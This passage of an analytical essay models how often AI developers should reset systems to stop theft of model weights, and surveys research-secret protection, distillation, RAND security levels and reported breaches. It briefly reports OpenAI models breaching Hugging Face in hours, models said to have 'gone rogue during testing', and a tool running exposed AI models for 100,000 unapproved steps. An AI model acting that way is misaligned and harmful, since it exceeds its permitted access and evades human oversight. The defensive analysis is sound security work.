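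The calculation assumes that the inspections work. Thiergart warned in her 2025 talk that covert sabotage might be very hard to detect and have only a gradual effect at first, yet still set a developer back substantially. If the inspections miss the intruder, the developer doesn't know to go back to a checkpoint, and resets only limit how long the tampering continues.

### Research secrets

The methods behind a model can be as valuable as its weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), examines how to protect techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. A developer can keep weights on a few secured servers, but this knowledge exists in code, documents, conversations and people's memories. The 20 experts in the study thought that even the least capable attackers could easily exploit human weaknesses, such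 as employees who talk too freely.

Former OpenAI employees told reporters that anybody with access to the company's code could see the technical details of many of its projects, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*. In October 2026, US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room, a device that resetting every computer in the building would not have removed.

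A thief can use stolen weights immediately, while a stolen research secret can improve every model the thief trains afterward, but only if the thief has computing power, data and skilled engineers. Secrets also lose value over time, because other researchers may discover the same method or a better one. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months from 2012 to 2023.

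Their main recommendation is to divide the secrets up so that no single person or system has access to all of them. At the second-highest of their five levels of protection, they also list some measures that developers would repeat on a schedule:

- Copies of sensitive data expire or delete themselves, so an intruder finds less to take.
- The developer replaces hardware at fixed intervals.
- Employees have to take holidays and rotate between jobs.

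Job rotation is the closest thing to a reset for insiders, since a new password doesn't stop them. It limits how long anyone works unsupervised, and others may notice irregularities when the usual person is away.

A rival can also copy some of a model's abilities without stealing weights or secrets. In *distillation*, a developer trains its own model on another model's answers. US agencies say six China-based companies did this on a large scale with Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). If a company collects the answers the way a customer would, it has no foothold for a reset to remove.

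### Three ways to spend money on protecting weights

A developer can try to prevent intrusions, slow down copying or reset more often. The theft rate from the model of interrupted copying, ν × (1 − T/δ0) a year, lets the developer compare these options.

Suppose attackers gain two footholds a year (ν), copying takes 28 hours (T) and the developer resets every week (δ0). That gives an average of 1.67 thefts a year and an 81 percent chance of at least one in a year. The table shows how this chance changes if the developer improves one of these three numbers by a given factor.

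| Improvement | Fewer footholds | More frequent resets, or slower copying |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 81% |
| 2 times | 57% | 74% |
| 4 times | 34% | 49% |
| 5 times | 28% | 28% |
| 6 times | 24% | 0% |

Halving the number of footholds always halves the number of thefts, so each further halving prevents fewer thefts than the one before. More frequent resets and slower copying, by contrast, remove a larger share of the remaining thefts with each step, until thefts stop. Weekly resets interrupt only one copy in six. Resetting twice as often, or making the copy take twice as long, raises this to two in six, so most thefts still succeed. At six times the frequency or copying time, the resets interrupt every copy.

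In this example, preventing footholds is better for improvements of less than five times, and more frequent resets or slower copying are better beyond that. In general, the two are equal when the improvement is by a factor of

δ0/T − 1

Halving the reset interval is better than halving the footholds only if the developer already resets more often than once every 3 × T, which is 84 hours here.

At 20,000 dollars per reset, weekly resets cost about 1 million dollars a year. Doubling their frequency costs another million and lowers the chance of a theft by only 7 percentage points. Daily resets cost 7.3 million dollars a year and lower the chance to zero. The developer can also reach the threshold by making copying take three times as long and resetting twice a week. Each copy then takes 84 hours, the same as the time between resets, so no copy finishes.

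The zero chance of theft under daily resets depends on the model's assumptions. If a thief copies the weights twice as fast as expected, in 14 hours, the chance rises to 57 percent. If one intruder in five can survive every reset, it is 33 percent even with the original copying time. Prevention that halves the number of footholds would lower these figures to 34 and 18 percent. Because prevention helps even when the developer is wrong about the copying time or the resets, it is the safer first investment. Money for more frequent resets is best spent on bringing the interval between them well below the expected copying time, since stopping short of that threshold achieves little.

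A developer can slow the copying of weights without slowing its whole network. RAND pointed out in 2024 that most work with weights doesn't require unrestricted access to the whole file. The developer can therefore let its staff and programs use the weights through an interface that makes copying them difficult.

### What happens when attacks become cheaper

An attacker without feedback drops out when the developer resets at a rate of 1/(2 × k1), where k1 is the cost of an intrusion. If that cost falls to a tenth, the developer has to reset ten times as often. In the running example, the interval shrinks from 60 days to 6, and the cost of the resets rises from 3.3 percent of the value of control to 33 percent. If resets become cheaper at the same pace as intrusions, the total cost of the resets stays at 3.3 percent.

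Cheaper attacks also make it worthwhile to steal less valuable weights. If a copy of the one-terabyte model is worth 400,000 dollars and the cost of an intrusion falls from 300,000 dollars to 30,000, the longest resecuring interval that deters a thief who enters at a random moment shrinks from 111 hours to 30. That is close to the time needed to copy the model, and at intervals shorter than the copying time, the price of an attack no longer matters.

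AI is probably making intrusions cheaper, although the evidence is more about speed than cost. People familiar with the matter told Business Standard that OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face in only hours, and that even a talented hacker would typically need a couple of weeks. These sources were anonymous and spoke while the investigation was still going on. The Indian Express reported that the models used substantial computing power and carried out more than 17,000 separate actions, so the attack may not have been cheap.

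Other attackers may not need such advanced models. Matt Suiche, an engineer at the AI security company Tolmo, said his company's agents had already achieved similar results without the latest models (The Straits Times, *OpenAI says AI models went rogue during testing*). He has a reason to think highly of such agents, since his company works on them.

Criminals can also make their victims pay for the computing power. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026) describes an attack tool that Symantec's researchers caught with a decoy. The tool looks for unprotected AI models on the internet and uses them to plan and carry out further break-ins. Its instructions allow up to 100,000 steps without human approval. The researchers said the individual techniques weren't new, but combining them in one tool lowers the skill an attacker needs.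 But the tool went after easy targets, so it doesn't show how much the cost of breaking into a well-defended AI developer has fallen.

AI-driven attacks have also been a problem for better-defended organizations. In November 2026, the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence discovered a breach that reached an unclassified system but no classified ones. According to Hackaday, the attackers are believed to have used ARTEX, an AI-driven tool that the FBI had warned about the week before.

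Slow reset schedules are also less effective against faster intruders, because the copying time T includes the time an intruder takes to find the weights after getting into the network. Suppose a human intruder needs two weeks to find them and an AI system needs six hours. Weekly resets would expel the human before the copying began. The AI system would need 34 hours in total to find and copy the weights, and 80 percent of its footholds would last that long under weekly resets. Daily resets would stop both intruders.

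Cheaper attacks are also likely to be more frequent. With 20 footholds a year instead of two, a theft would be almost certain under weekly resets. Daily resets would still prevent every theft if they removed every intruder, but otherwise they would have to be more reliable to keep the risk the same. If one intruder in fifty survived them, the chance of a theft within a year would be 33 percent, the same as if one in five survived with two footholds a year.

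Defenders can use AI as well. Hugging Face detected and analysed the July intrusion largely with its own AI tools. If AI also reduces the effort needed for checks and resets, defenders can do them more often. Nobody seems to have measured whether the effort needed to attack or to defend is falling faster.

### RAND's security levels

RAND's 2024 report on AI model weights defines five security levels by the kind of attacker each should be able to stop, because a defence that deters criminals may not deter a government. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues apply the same five groups of attackers to research secrets.

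| Security level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort or have no particular target |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Leading state-backed groups in most of their standard operations |
| 5 | The most capable states in most of their top-priority operations |

In FlipIt's terms, a higher security level raises the cost of an intrusion and lowers the number of footholds. The levels describe a developer's defences as a whole, so they can't be used to calculate how often to reset.

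AI developers commit in their published safety policies to protecting the weights of more dangerous models against increasingly sophisticated thieves, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Their actual security levels are harder to establish because they don't publish the details. In May 2025, Thiergart estimated from the outside that most leading developers were completing level 2 and moving towards level 3, while a few might have begun level 4. Another outside estimate, in the 2026 newsletter *Closing the AI Security Gap*, puts them at roughly level 3. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says that the industry's current best practices don't reach level 5.

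*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the first version of a standard for security level 5. OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work in August 2026, according to a source cited by The Indian Express. The same article quotes a former researcher arguing that competition is too intense for AI companies to give up speed for security.

A developer at level 3 can't count on deterring a government that badly wants its weights, so its resets would have to interrupt the attacker while the weights are being copied. But the most capable states are also the most likely to have software that survives a reset. Frequent resets can therefore supplement stronger defences here but not replace them.

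### Known thefts of weights

The second *International AI Safety Report* states that no theft of model weights had been confirmed as of December 2025. Press reports described the earlier Meta and Mistral cases as leaks.

This record suggests that the example's theft rate is too high for leading developers. If five of them each lost weights 1.67 times a year, there would be about eight thefts a year. But developers may not notice a theft, or may not disclose it, so the lack of confirmed cases doesn't show that there have been none.

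A possible case at Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers, came to light in November 2026. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that the company discovered one breach on 6 October and that intruders reached its development machines in another on 24 October. Two breaches in less than three weeks is a much higher rate than the example's two footholds a year, though one month at one company is weak evidence of the average rate.

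The reports disagree about what the intruders accessed. Greig mentions datasets and "other AI-related data". The Russian business publication Инк reports that Fireworks listed model weights among the compromised data, and Seyfferth (2026), in *Fireworks AI meldet den zweiten Hackerangriff binnen Wochen*, also mentions weights. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks*, citing Bloomberg, reports that intruders in the earlier breach reached partially created models in some cases. None of these reports proves that anyone took a complete, usable copy of a model. Since Fireworks specialises in open models, which anyone can download, any secret weights were probably versions that customers had adapted for their own use.

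Fireworks noticed suspicious activity on the same day that the intruders reached its development machines, Инк reports. Even same-day detection may be too late for small models, because a thief copying 10 megabytes a second could take a 10-gigabyte model in about 17 minutes. No practical reset schedule would interrupt that. The intruders also obtained credentials belonging to Cursor, a Fireworks customer that makes programming software, and used them to publish a malicious extension. Cursor says it blocked the last of this activity on 1 November, but no one can stop a thief from using weights that have already been copied.
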